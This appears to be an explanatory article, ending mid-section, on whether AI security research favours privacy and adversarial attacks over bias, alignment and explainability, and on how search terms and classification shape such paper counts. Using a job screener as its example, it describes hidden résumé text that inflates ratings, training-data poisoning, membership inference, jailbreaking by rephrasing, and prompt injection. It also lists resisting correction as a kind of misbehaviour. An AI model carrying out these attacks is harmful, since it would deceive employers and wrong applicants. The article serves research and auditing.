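# Why AI security research studies privacy and adversarial attacks more than bias and alignment

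## What do privacy, adversarial attack, bias, alignment and explainability mean in this research?

Some AI researchers study how a model can leak personal data from the records it learned from (privacy), or how a person can deliberately make a model fail (adversarial attacks). Others study whether a model treats groups of people differently (bias), whether it pursues the goal its developers intended (alignment), and how to find out why it gave a particular answer (explainability). Reviews of AI security often report far more papers on privacy leaks and adversarial attacks than on bias, alignment and explainability. Whether that holds depends on what each term covers and which papers are counted.

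### Six ways a job screener can go wrong

All of these problems can arise in a model that screens job applications. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), such a model reads a job description and a résumé and rates the pair "no match", "potential match" or "strong match". Suppose a company trained a model like this on several years of old applications and the ratings its recruiters gave them.

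An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs or training data that makes the model fail. One kind is an adversarial input. For example, an unqualified applicant can hide text in a résumé that a recruiter won't notice but that leads the model to raise the rating. Mu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings, and counted an attack as successful when the rating rose by at least one level. Some types of hidden content succeeded more than 80% of the time. Security researchers start such a study from a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and can do, and what the attacker wants. Here the attacker is an applicant who controls one résumé and wants a better rating than it deserves.

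The attacker can also act before the company trains the model. Someone with access to the old applications could add false ones, or change the recruiters' ratings, so that the model learns to favour graduates of a certain college. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general pattern, in which attackers put erroneous records into a training set and the model trained on them misbehaves. Poisoned training data affects everyone the model rates afterwards, whereas hidden text helps one applicant.

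A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Suppose a manager suspects that an employee applied for a job elsewhere three years ago. If the manager can submit the employee's résumé to the other company's screener and tell from the response that the model was trained on it, that confirms the suspicion. The attack requires no stolen file, and the screener's ratings may all be correct. Privacy research also covers surveillance and defences such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals.

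In this literature, bias usually means systematic differences in how a system treats or portrays groups of people, and it can occur without an attacker. Fairness research defines, measures or reduces it. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to invite job candidates to a phone interview. The candidates came in pairs whose profiles matched in everything except the name, which was distinctively Black or distinctively White, and each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, invited the White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. The models from 2024 and later either showed no significant gap or favored the Black-named candidates by up to 3.01 points. A gap in either direction counts as bias. The study included only one model from the older generation, so it is limited evidence of a change between generations,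 but it does show that a company cannot tell which group its screening software favors, if any, without testing it. Gao and colleagues also report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what human values require. The company wants good employees, but it trained the screener on recruiters' ratings, which are only a stand-in for that goal. The model can become excellent at predicting what recruiters like and still pass over strong candidates whom recruiters tend to overlook. Researchers call this a misaligned objective, but they disagree about what alignment requires. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg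 and Miller, 2025) finds that safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property that they can verify, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the objective represents. A safety researcher would check whether the screener serves the company's goal, and an ethics researcher would also ask whether that goal is fair to the applicants.

Finally, an applicant may get a rejection that nobody can explain. Explainability covers methods that show why a model gave an output, while the related term interpretability means the study of a model's internal workings. The reasons a language model gives for its output may be wrong. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, audited four language models as résumé screeners and looked at 2,191 cases in which someone tried to reverse a decision. The attempt succeeded in 93 cases, and in all of them the model's stated justification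 had a new fault, such as a finding, unsupported by the résumé, that the applicant met a requirement. A new fault also appeared in 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held. The audit compared the stated reasons with the résumé and the rules, so it could not establish what inside the model produced the decision, which is much harder to find out.

### Security, safety and ethics

These problems fall into three research fields. AI security is research on protecting AI systems, and the data in them, from people who try to attack or misuse them. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. AI ethics is research on the harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. By these definitions, the hidden text, the poisoned data and the membership inference attack are security problems,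 the misaligned objective is a safety problem, and the biased outcome and the unexplained rejection are ethics problems.

Security work usually deals with intentional harm, and safety work with accidents. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver notice accidental damage. It doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because they can compute a new checksum. Stopping them requires cryptography with a secret key. Qi and colleagues draw the distinction a little differently, with safety work protecting the world from the system and security work protecting the system from malicious outsiders.

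Not everyone draws the borders in these places. Lin and colleagues put bias under safety, because it is a harm that nobody intended. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) goes further and defines safety so that it takes in fairness, transparency and ethical behaviour as well as alignment, which leaves little for a separate field of ethics. *Security-First AI* (2025) does much the same. On the other side, Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, keep ethics separate and reserve "safety" for aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They chose this narrow meaning deliberately, because it matches the one that the large AI developers use in their own safety policies. Qi and colleagues note that some researchers place security problems inside safety while others treat safety as a part of security. The job screener shows how far two of these schemes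 differ:

| Problem in the job screener | *Security-First AI* | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a résumé | Security | Safety, if the screener is a large language model |
| Different treatment by name | Safety | Ethics, in most cases |
| Learning to please recruiters | Safety | Safety, if the model is highly capable |
| Rejection without a reason | Safety | Ethics, if the explanation is for the applicant |

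Some problems belong to more than one of these categories, however the categories are defined. Tuovinen and Halunen (2024), in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, point out that an attacker could poison training data to make a system biased. If someone did this to the screener, the attack would be a security problem and the resulting bias an ethical one. They also discuss an earlier review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found eleven common principles. Privacy is one of them, but security comes up only under privacy and the duty to avoid harm. Tuovinen and Halunen conclude that security is better understood as a precondition for the other principles. Privacy therefore belongs to both security and ethics, which matters when comparing how much each field studies it.

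### How researchers count papers

A study of publication patterns begins with a corpus, the set of papers it counts. Silva and Oduro counted 69,290 main-programme papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025, after dropping 54 without a usable abstract. They left out workshops, journals and preprints. Roytburg and Miller covered twelve conferences, kept archival workshop papers, and began with 102,329 papers. Other reviewers count only the papers they find by searching for "AI security". These choices are all defensible, but they can lead to different results.

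Next the researchers have to find the relevant papers. They can read a few hundred by hand, but searching a larger set by keyword takes less work. Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, kept every paper that matched at least one, and then had a language model judge whether each paper was on the subject, which left 6,442 papers. The second step is needed because a paper can match a keyword and be about something else. Silva and Oduro observe that "alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be a statistical term unrelated to discrimination. A keyword list also misses relevant papers whose abstracts use none of the listed words.

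Silva and Oduro used a language model, rather than keywords, to screen all the titles and abstracts. It selected 8,374 candidates, which a second model with longer instructions narrowed to 6,408. To test the labels, they ran another company's model on a sample, and one of the two researchers judged the cases where the models disagreed. The researcher agreed with the study's own labels in 96 of 131 cases. This is somewhat reassuring but, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge, the check cannot catch a paper that both models mislabeled.

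When researchers use language models to classify papers, they write the category definitions into the instructions themselves, so two careful studies can file the same paper under different fields. They must also decide whether a paper may have more than one subject. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main class. Roytburg and Miller scored papers by the proportion of safety keywords among their matches, which left 609 papers, 9.5% of the total, as a mixture of safety and ethics. Privacy is hard to classify under any such rule. Silva and Oduro file methods for training on private data under ethics, but attacks that extract data from large language models under safety.

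Last comes the arithmetic. A study can report a count, the number of papers on a subject, or a share, the subject's papers as a percentage of some larger total:

share = 100 × (papers on the subject) ÷ (all papers in the total)

The two can move in opposite directions, because the share depends on how fast everything else grows. Silva and Oduro supply a clear case. In 2020 they found 34 safety papers, and 55.9% of them, about 19, tried to interpret or understand models. In 2025 they found 1,282 safety papers, of which 32.5%, about 417, did so. The count rose about 22-fold. Safety papers as a whole rose about 38-fold, so the share fell by more than twenty points. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that researchers were losing interest in how models work, when they were publishing far more about it than before. (The 2020 share is also shaky, since with 34 papers a single one is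 worth almost three points.)

The choice of total matters just as much. The ten conferences together accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. The same interpretability work grew from about 0.3% to about 2.1% of those papers, even though it shrank as a share of safety research.

### The claim about AI security

The claim that privacy and attacks dominate comes from reviews of papers described as security research. Because security research is about attackers, these reviews easily include a paper on instructions hidden in a résumé, but may never include one on how a résumé screener treats Black and White names. Some of the imbalance could therefore come from how papers are classified. The claim could still be true, but it would apply only to work described as security research.

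The claim that AI security research studies privacy and adversarial attacks more than bias and alignment raises three questions. The first is whether it is true, for which body of papers, and by count or by share. The second is why it would be true, since a real difference might reflect how hard the problems are, what journals and conferences reward, or who funds the work. The third is what follows for people who build, secure or audit AI systems. For example, a company that took its list of risks for an AI résumé screener directly from the security literature might prepare well for applicants who hide text in their résumés but never test whether changing an applicant's name changes the result.

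## Do reviews of AI security find more work on privacy and attacks?

Some do, but the answer depends heavily on the reviewer's search terms. Seven reviews and keyword studies since 2020 cover AI security or the closely related fields of AI safety, "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI". In one, privacy is the largest subject and hardly any papers cover attacks. In another, the central subject is the jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and privacy is somewhat separate. In a third, adversarial attacks rank sixth out of eight subjects. None of the seven shows both privacy and attacks, counted separately, ahead of bias, alignment and explainability.

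### Which subjects lead

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research from just before ChatGPT, Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024) found that privacy and security was the most common main subject. Of 254 studies, they put 95 (38%, by their rounding) under privacy-preserving and secure AI, 85 under ethical AI, 46 under explainable AI and 28 under trustworthy AI. They meant to cover 2020 and 2021, though many of the studies date from 2022.

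Most of the 95 concern ways to protect data while a model learns from it. The largest group, 35 studies, covers federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals or phones each train a copy of a model on their own data and send back only the updates, not the data. Another 26 cover methods of computing on data that stays encrypted or hidden, differential privacy, or combinations of such techniques. Only 7 deal with security threats. They include a test of membership inference attacks and a comparison of defences against adversarial inputs (also called adversarial examples).

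By this count, studies of ethics outnumber studies of threats by 85 to 7, but the comparison is no fairer than the one it seems to overturn, because Göllner and colleagues excluded papers that discussed AI in the context of cybersecurity. They also defined secure AI as the protection of personal data, so a paper on fooling an image classifier did not clearly fit their scheme. The total for privacy is skewed too, because every study had to contain the word "privacy" and a word beginning with "ethic", "explain" or "trust". This excluded any paper on discrimination in hiring that never mentioned privacy. A paper on encryption could meet the second condition by accident, since cryptographers often write about "trusted hardware" and "trusted third parties".

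Attacks are much more prominent in the literature on language models. In *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Singh and Gupta (2026) mapped the keywords of 410 papers as a network, linking keywords that were listed on the same paper. "Jailbreak", "prompt injection" (the use of crafted text to override a model's instructions) and "adversarial attack" had strong links to "large language model" at the centre. "Data leakage", "membership inference attack" and "differential privacy" formed a separate group, with strong links to each other and weak links to the prompt-based attacks. Singh and Gupta call privacy a niche theme, meaning that it is well developed but poorly connected. The label doesn't measure the number of privacy papers.

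Singh and Gupta's evidence on prompt injection is mixed. They mapped each theme by centrality (how strongly it connects to other themes) and density (how strongly its own keywords connect to each other). Prompt injection scored low on both, which they label emerging or declining. Their discussion, however, describes jailbreaks and prompt injection as motor themes, the label for themes that score high on both. The case for jailbreaks is better, because the word also stands out among the trend topics of recent years.

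The search terms leaned towards leaks rather than jailbreaks. Each paper had to contain at least one of eight terms for attacks or leaks, and five of the eight concern leaks of data or of the model itself, such as membership inference and model inversion (the reconstruction of training data from a model). Jailbreaks were still central in the results, which is some evidence that they are central to this literature. The search provides no such evidence about bias, because a paper that tests language models with Black and White names, as Gao and colleagues did for hiring, would count only if it also mentioned something like a jailbreak or a data leak.

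Adversarial attacks are a smaller subject in the literature on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, partly to show that AI safety covers much more than the risk of human extinction. They sorted the papers by the kind of risk they address. From most to least frequent, the kinds are:

1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring, which includes work on explaining models
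3. misspecification, where developers misunderstand what a system is for or what it requires
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes misaligned goals
5. unsafe exploration, where a system that learns by trial and error does harm while learning
6. adversarial attacks
7. data that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction

Explainability and alignment both belong to larger groups than attacks do. This doesn't quite reverse the claim that research favors privacy and attacks, because the monitoring group also includes privacy violations and breaches of ethical principles, and explainability alone might be smaller than adversarial attacks. Bias has no group of its own.

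The selection may also have left out attack papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept a paper only if its authors gave a clear need for safe AI as their motivation, which a security researcher describing an attack may not do. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, so it missed the sharp rise in papers on language-model vulnerabilities that Singh and Gupta found in 2024 and 2025, after few in 2022 and a marked increase in 2023. Noise and outliers probably ranked first partly because of the search terms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers on AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and in statistics a robust method is one that copes with bad data.

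A study that used a broader set of search terms found a more even spread of topics. *Who cares about trust?*, published by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, describes the study, by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco. They took keywords from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which treats security, privacy, explainability and fairness as features of trustworthy AI. They then searched the Map of Science, a tool that groups research articles into clusters, and found 18 clusters in which at least 25% of the articles matched. ETO reports that privacy protection, explainability and robustness seem particularly prevalent in these clusters, with significant activity on fairness and gender bias too.

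On this reading, explainability is on a par with privacy, and only fairness might lag. But the reading is rough because it relies on concepts that an algorithm attached to each cluster. The 18 clusters hold 29,858 articles from five years, including articles that matched none of the keywords. The 25% threshold guarantees only about 7,500 matches.

### Do the reviews call bias, alignment or explainability neglected?

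It is hard to find a review that explicitly claims researchers neglect these three subjects. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) comes closest. It collected 608 papers and concluded that AI safety research is "heavily skewed toward technical domains", but the scholarship it found missing was on governance, ethics and policy. Explainability is largely technical, as is much of the work on alignment, so a skew towards technical fields could favour both.

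Azmi and colleagues' figures also measure where papers were published rather than what they were about. They used Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and classified each paper by its journal or proceedings, so a fairness paper at a computer science conference counts as computer science. They report that about 67% of the papers were in computer science, engineering and mathematics, and about 13.6% in the social sciences, arts and humanities. These are percentages of all the field labels, because a paper can have several. Of the 608 papers, 455 (75%) have the computer science label and 77 (13%) have the social sciences label.

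The papers' keywords reflect their topics more closely, and by that measure the gap is modest. "Adversarial machine learning" appears on 6.58% of the papers (40) and "AI ethics" on 4.11% (25). Azmi and colleagues recommend that ethicists, lawyers and social scientists work more with technical researchers, but their data cannot show why the technical fields dominate.

Singh and Gupta also list gaps in the research, and neither bias nor explainability is among them. The nearest item is governance and risk management. They write that policy-oriented publications "remain on the periphery" because researchers have "a focus on mitigation" and fail to consider organisational and ethical issues, but this reason describes the gap more than it explains it. The other gaps they list are the concerns of people who already work on attacks. They want research that combines prompt attacks with privacy attacks,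 tests of whole systems as companies deploy them, shared benchmarks, and studies that follow a vulnerability from one version of a model to the next.

*The ethical security of large language models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has a section on bias, alongside sections on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), data privacy and human autonomy. Liu and colleagues reviewed 73 articles, including some on bias because they searched for work on ethics and social impact as well as on security, threats and defence. They name alignment with human values as one of four directions for future work, but they don't count articles by subject or say that any subject has too few.

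These reviews therefore offer more support for a weaker claim, that governance and policy get little attention in work on AI safety and security. The neglect of bias, alignment or explainability can only be inferred from the absence of those subjects in the reviews, which may result from how the reviews searched for papers.

### How search terms change the result

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) shows most clearly how this happens. It searched Scopus and two other databases for papers from 1985 to 2019, with a separate query for each subject. The query for adversarial robustness was just the phrase "adversarial examples", so any paper containing that phrase was counted. For fairness, a paper had to contain "AI" or "algorithmic", one of "bias", "fairness" or "discrimination", and also the word "ethics". The query for value alignment required "ethics" too. A computer science paper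 that measured discrimination in a lending algorithm but never used the word "ethics" was therefore left out of the fairness count.

Juric and colleagues had a reason for the extra words. They adjusted their queries until about 90% of the results in a sample were relevant, a property they call purity. "Adversarial examples" has hardly any meaning outside this research, so the phrase can reach a high purity alone. "Bias", with its separate statistical meaning, cannot. But purity doesn't measure how many relevant papers a query misses. For that one needs recall, the proportion of all the relevant papers that the query finds. The two together determine the count:

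papers counted = relevant papers × recall ÷ purity

Suppose researchers had written 1,000 papers on each of two subjects. A query for the first with 90% recall and 90% purity would return 1,000 papers. If the query for the second had the same purity but only 30% recall, it would return 333. A reviewer would report that the first subject gets three times as much attention, and the whole difference would come from the queries. Juric and colleagues checked purity but not recall, and they acknowledge that their queries may have made their counts too high or too low.

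It is hard to tell how much this affected the results. Juric and colleagues found that interpretability contributed most to the field's growth, that adversarial robustness and value alignment grew strongly, and that fairness and privacy grew slightly. Requiring the word "ethics" may have lowered the count for fairness, but value alignment grew strongly with "ethics" in its query, so the word can't be the whole explanation. Privacy was at a different disadvantage, because they searched for it only in titles, abstracts and keywords but searched for every other subject in all fields of the record. A query that misses many papers makes a graph of yearly counts look flatter, although percentage growth stays the same if the query misses the same share each year.

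The other studies used the same search for every subject. This avoids uneven queries, but the condition for including a paper favors some subjects over others. The last column below applies each study's condition to a paper reporting a test of whether hiring software treats Black and White applicants differently.

| Study | Databases and years | What the search required | Papers | Would a test of hiring bias get in? |
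|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar; 1985–2019 | A separate query for each subject | A separate count for each subject | Only if it mentions "ethics" |
| Göllner and colleagues | ACM, IEEE, SpringerLink, ScienceDirect; 2020–2021 | An AI term, "privacy", and a word beginning with "ethic", "explain" or "trust" | 254 | Only if it mentions privacy |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Web of Science, Scopus; to November 2023 | An AI term, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life | 383 | Only if its authors cite a need for safe AI |
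| Toney and Probasco, as described by ETO | Merged Academic Corpus; five years | Keywords from NIST's framework | 29,858 in 18 clusters | Probably |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus; 1995 to June 2025 | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 608 | Only if it uses one of these phrases |
| Liu and colleagues | Web of Science, Scopus, Ei Village, China Knowledge Network; 2020 to January 2024 | Terms for language models, ethics, security, threats, defence and social impact | 73 | Probably, if it tests a language model |
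| Singh and Gupta | Scopus, Web of Science; 2021–2025 | A language-model term, an attack or leak term, and "security" or "vulnerability" | 410 | Only if it mentions an attack or a leak |

Five of the seven studies would include a paper on hiring bias only if it also used a term or had a motive from another subject.

Keyword searches also tend to favour security subjects for a more general reason. Security researchers have coined terms that nobody else uses, such as "membership inference", so a search for one of these terms finds their papers with few false matches. "Bias" and "alignment" are less distinctive, so a reviewer has to add qualifying words, each of which excludes some relevant papers. None of the seven studies measured how many. The loss could be small, but it is more likely to reduce the counts for bias and alignment than those for attacks.

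Databases also leave out some research, probably alignment work most of all. Juric and colleagues note that much interesting AI safety work appears only in preprints, blog posts and blog comments, and that some organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of alignment research, chose not to publish most of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh covered preprints only in part and left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites where alignment researchers discuss their ideas. Singh and Gupta missed papers that exist only as preprints, which must include many on jailbreaks, so this gap affects attack research too.

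### What a keyword review can show

If a reviewer collects papers by searching for the word "security", many of them will be about attacks because of how they were chosen. Singh and Gupta's search is stricter, since it requires the name of an attack or a leak. They tried more general security terms but dropped them because the results included too many papers that weren't about vulnerabilities. This was sensible for a review of vulnerabilities, but it means the resulting 410 papers can't be used as evidence that researchers prefer attacks to bias, because the search selected for attacks and leaks.

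Comparisons are more reliable between subjects that had an equal chance of being included in a review. Papers on jailbreaks and papers on membership inference could both match Singh and Gupta's search, so the weak links they found between the two are informative. Trends over time can also be useful if the query stays the same. Azmi and colleagues counted 38 papers that used the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI" in 2020 and 198 in 2024, a fivefold increase. Some of that increase may come from authors who adopted a fashionable phrase for work they would once have called something else.

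Testing the claim would require a corpus that doesn't depend on the vocabulary of any one subject. A reviewer could start with every paper published by a set of journals or conferences, read a random sample by hand, and check what proportion of the relevant papers each query finds. With the recall for each subject, the formula above would turn the raw counts into fair estimates. Counts of all papers accepted by large conferences come closer to this design than any keyword review does.

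## Is the imbalance also found at the large machine-learning conferences?

The imbalance is mostly absent at the large machine-learning conferences. At ten large conferences between 2020 and 2025, researchers published almost twice as many papers on fairness as on privacy, and more on the internal workings of models than on attacks against language models. It is still unknown whether papers on attacks of every kind outnumber those on fairness, because the most detailed count has no figure for attacks on image classifiers and similar models. Whether there are more papers on attacks or on alignment depends on how one classifies red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave.

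### Ten conferences and four classes

Most of these figures come from Silva and Oduro, who studied whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. They did not set out to compare research on attacks with research on bias, which explains some of the gaps in their figures.

Four of the ten conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) cover machine learning in general and supply 52,977 of the 69,290 papers. Three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) supply 14,605. The other three (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) are about the ethics and social effects of AI and supply only 1,708. None of the ten is a security conference, so a paper presenting a new attack at USENIX Security isn't counted. The count therefore helps show whether the imbalance extends to machine learning in general, but it provides little evidence about security specialists.

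The language model that screened the titles and abstracts sorted papers into four classes. Two were ethics and the narrow kind of safety described earlier, which covers only highly capable systems. The third, reliability and explainable AI, covered robustness, uncertainty and explanation for deployed models or models built for one task, such as labelling photographs. The fourth, general machine learning, covered everything else.

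Silva and Oduro instructed the model to choose ethics or safety when it was unsure, because a second stage could remove a paper kept by mistake but could not recover one that the first stage had dropped. In the second stage, a related model rated the concern in each paper as a side note, a goal equal to others, or the primary goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers that treated it as a side note, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The model gave each of these one main subject.

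Besides the human check described earlier, Silva and Oduro tested the labels by rerunning both stages on samples with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. They agreed on whether the concern was central 85% of the time, but about 77% of the papers pass this test, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46 for this second judgment. The totals of 4,226 and 2,182 are therefore approximate.

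The two models agreed more on subjects, putting a paper in the same broad group, such as "fairness and discrimination" or "privacy and surveillance", 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. This is good support for comparing fairness with privacy, but it doesn't show whether the models can tell red-teaming from adversarial robustness, because both belong to the same group.

### Fairness and privacy

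These counts matter most for the claim about AI security. "Alignment training" means training a model to behave as its developers intend. "Scalable oversight" refers to ways for people to supervise systems whose work is hard to check.

| Main subject | Class | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all 69,290 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Ethics | 1,778 | 2.6% |
| Privacy | Ethics | 949 | 1.4% |
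| Interpretability | Safety | 761 | 1.1% |
| Red-teaming | Safety | 422 | 0.6% |
| Alignment training | Safety | 398 | 0.6% |
| Adversarial robustness of language models and agents | Safety | 127 | 0.2% |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 113 | 0.2% |
| Explanations for the people a decision affects | Ethics | 31 | under 0.1% |

About half of the fairness papers (883) concern who gets what, such as which applicants a model recommends for a loan or a job. Another 690 concern how systems portray groups, including through stereotypes, and 205 concern systems that work less well for some groups than for others.

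The figure for privacy is a little too low because it omits the data-extraction attacks that Silva and Oduro file under safety, but this can't account for the gap. Even if all 422 red-teaming papers and 127 adversarial robustness papers were about extracting data, privacy would have 949 + 549 = 1,498 papers, still 280 fewer than fairness. A larger error would have to come from privacy papers that the model put under reliability or general machine learning. Some papers on federated learning may have gone there, if their abstracts present the method as a way to train faster and mention privacy only in passing.

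Fairness's lead over privacy depends on which conferences one reads. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy, and the rest are split among fairness, governance, copyright, misinformation and other topics. Fairness and privacy are therefore close at these two conferences, possibly with privacy ahead. Much of fairness's lead comes from other conferences. The three ethics conferences published about a third of all the ethics papers, roughly 1,445, and researchers at the language-processing conferences have good reason to study stereotypes in text.

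The ethics conferences are unlikely to account for all of fairness's 829-paper lead over privacy. Excluding FAccT, AIES and EAAMO would erase the lead only if fairness papers there outnumbered privacy papers by at least 829. Well over half of the 1,445 ethics papers at these conferences would then have to be about fairness, but Silva and Oduro describe ethics research at FAccT and AIES as spread across governance, participation and accountability.

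Researchers can publish many fairness papers without looking closely at many particular groups. Only 254 papers in the corpus make race a central or substantial topic, and 139 of those appeared at the three ethics conferences. The four general machine-learning conferences published 30 of them in six years. Fairness papers there may mostly propose general methods that take any grouping of people as an input, though the counts don't show whether this is so. Silva and Oduro coded race from abstracts alone, so papers that discuss it only in the body are missing.

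### Is red-teaming an attack or a test of alignment?

A paper might present a program that repeatedly rephrases a request until a chatbot explains how to make a weapon. A security researcher would see this as an attack, because the attacker can type anything into the chat window and wants an answer the chatbot should refuse to give. An alignment researcher would see it as a test that finds where the developers failed to train the chatbot to refuse. Both descriptions are accurate and could easily appear in the same abstract.

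Silva and Oduro had to put such papers somewhere, and they made red-teaming a subject within safety, next to adversarial robustness. A reader who wants to compare attacks with alignment has to decide again, and the answer changes with the decision:

| | Work on attacks | Work on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming counts as security | 127 + 422 = 549 | 398 + 113 = 511 |
| Red-teaming counts as a test of alignment | 127 | 398 + 113 + 422 = 933 |

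Both rows cover the same papers, but the top row has 38 more on attacks than on alignment, while the bottom row has more than seven times as many on alignment as on attacks.

Most people would want to split the red-teaming papers, sending some to each side. If *r* of the 422 count as work on attacks, then:

attacks = 127 + *r*

alignment = 511 + (422 − *r*) = 933 − *r*

Attacks lead only if *r* is above 403, meaning that over 95% of the 422 papers count as security research. Counting 20 of them as tests of alignment instead would reverse the order. Such a small lead is well within the labelling error, since two language models put 15% of papers in different subject groups even when the groups were broad.

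A red-teaming paper could reasonably be counted as security research if its abstract states a threat model. Nobody has sorted the 422 papers this way, so the top and bottom rows are best read as the upper and lower limits for attacks on language models.

A separate count, posted online in 2026, includes more papers on alignment than on attacks. Of the 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025, 2,328 were on safety. Interpretability is again the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness with 298, and red-teaming with 286. Scalable oversight is further down the list, with 164. The totals are 621 papers on alignment and 584 on attacks if red-teaming counts as security, or 907 and 298 if it counts as a test of alignment.

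This is only weak confirmation, because both counts used a model from the DeepSeek family, nearly the same four classes and similar lists of subjects, so they probably share some mistakes. They still differ on where red-teaming ends. The count of three conferences has 298 papers on adversarial robustness, while the count of ten has 127. The 2026 papers explain part of this difference, since they make up 999 of the 2,328. But the number is less than half as large even though the corpus has seven more conferences, so the models do not identify this subject consistently.

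### Attacks on image classifiers

Researchers were changing a few pixels in photographs to make classifiers mistake one object for another before anyone tried to jailbreak a chatbot. Silva and Oduro class such attacks as reliability research if the target is a narrow vision model, and as safety research only if it is a language model or an agent. They list subjects for the ethics and safety classes but not for reliability, so the 549 papers in the top row above leave out attacks on narrow vision models, which may be the larger branch of attack research.

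For attacks to overtake fairness, the reliability class and general machine learning would have to contain at least 1,230 papers on attacks against narrow models (549 + 1,230 = 1,779). That is about one in every 56 papers at these conferences, which is quite possible. Juric and colleagues had already found strong growth in work on adversarial examples by 2019, and attacks on image classifiers remained a standard topic in machine learning afterwards. So the corpus can't be used to tell whether attacks or fairness has more papers.

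The second-stage model also recorded each paper's methods, sometimes several per paper, which gives a partial measure that doesn't depend on the subject labels. About 467 safety papers (21.4%) designed an attack, as did about 148 ethics papers (3.5%), and many of the attacks in the ethics papers were presumably on privacy. The total of about 615 papers is roughly a third of the number on fairness. This count is also incomplete, because it covers only the two classes that reached the second stage.

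The table also undercounts explainability papers, because explanation methods for narrow models are in the reliability class too. The 761 interpretability papers mostly study models' internal workings. Only the 31 papers on explanations for affected people are clearly about giving an applicant a reason for a rejection. Breaking the reliability class down by subject would add papers to both attacks and explainability.

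This makes it hard to defend the full claim that privacy and attacks get more attention at these conferences than bias, alignment and explainability together. Privacy and attacks, including red-teaming, have 1,498 papers, while fairness, interpretability, alignment training and scalable oversight have 3,050. To reverse the totals, the missing class would have to add over 1,550 more papers on attacks than on explanations.

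### A count with keywords

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has a rougher count that is much closer to even. It uses keywords to find "responsible AI" papers at the four general machine-learning conferences, plus FAccT and AIES. It found 1,521 such papers in 2025: 641 on security and safety, 462 on fairness and bias, 405 on transparency and explainability, and 248 on privacy and data governance. The topic counts add up to more than 1,521 because a paper can count under several topics.

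The larger number of "safety" papers may not support the reviews of AI security, because the category includes more than security. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) explains that it covers protecting systems against attacks, limiting the misuse of AI, and risks from the systems themselves, such as false statements and the dangers of advanced AI. Attack papers and alignment papers are therefore counted together, and attack papers alone would outnumber fairness papers only if they made up at least 463 of the 641 safety papers, or 72%.

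If all 641 papers are counted as work on attacks, privacy and attacks have 248 + 641 = 889 papers, and fairness and explainability have 462 + 405 = 867. That is a lead of 22 papers, the largest possible imbalance. Counting just 12 of the 641 as work on alignment instead would reverse it.

The order of the topics is also recent. In Stanford HAI's count for 2023, transparency and explainability was the largest of the four topics, with 393 papers, followed by security and safety with 276, privacy with 213 and fairness with 212. A year later fairness had 408 papers and privacy had 186. Silva and Oduro found no such sudden change. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout the six years they studied, and privacy stayed near 22%. The jump in Stanford HAI's count may come partly from the wording of abstracts, which a keyword search picks up and a model that classifies papers by their main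 focus would partly discount.

### Why two classifications of the same papers disagree

Roytburg and Miller, who built their corpus to study co-authorship, covered many of the same conferences. They found nearly equal numbers of papers with only safety keywords (2,874) and only ethics keywords (2,959), while Silva and Oduro found nearly two ethics papers for each safety paper.

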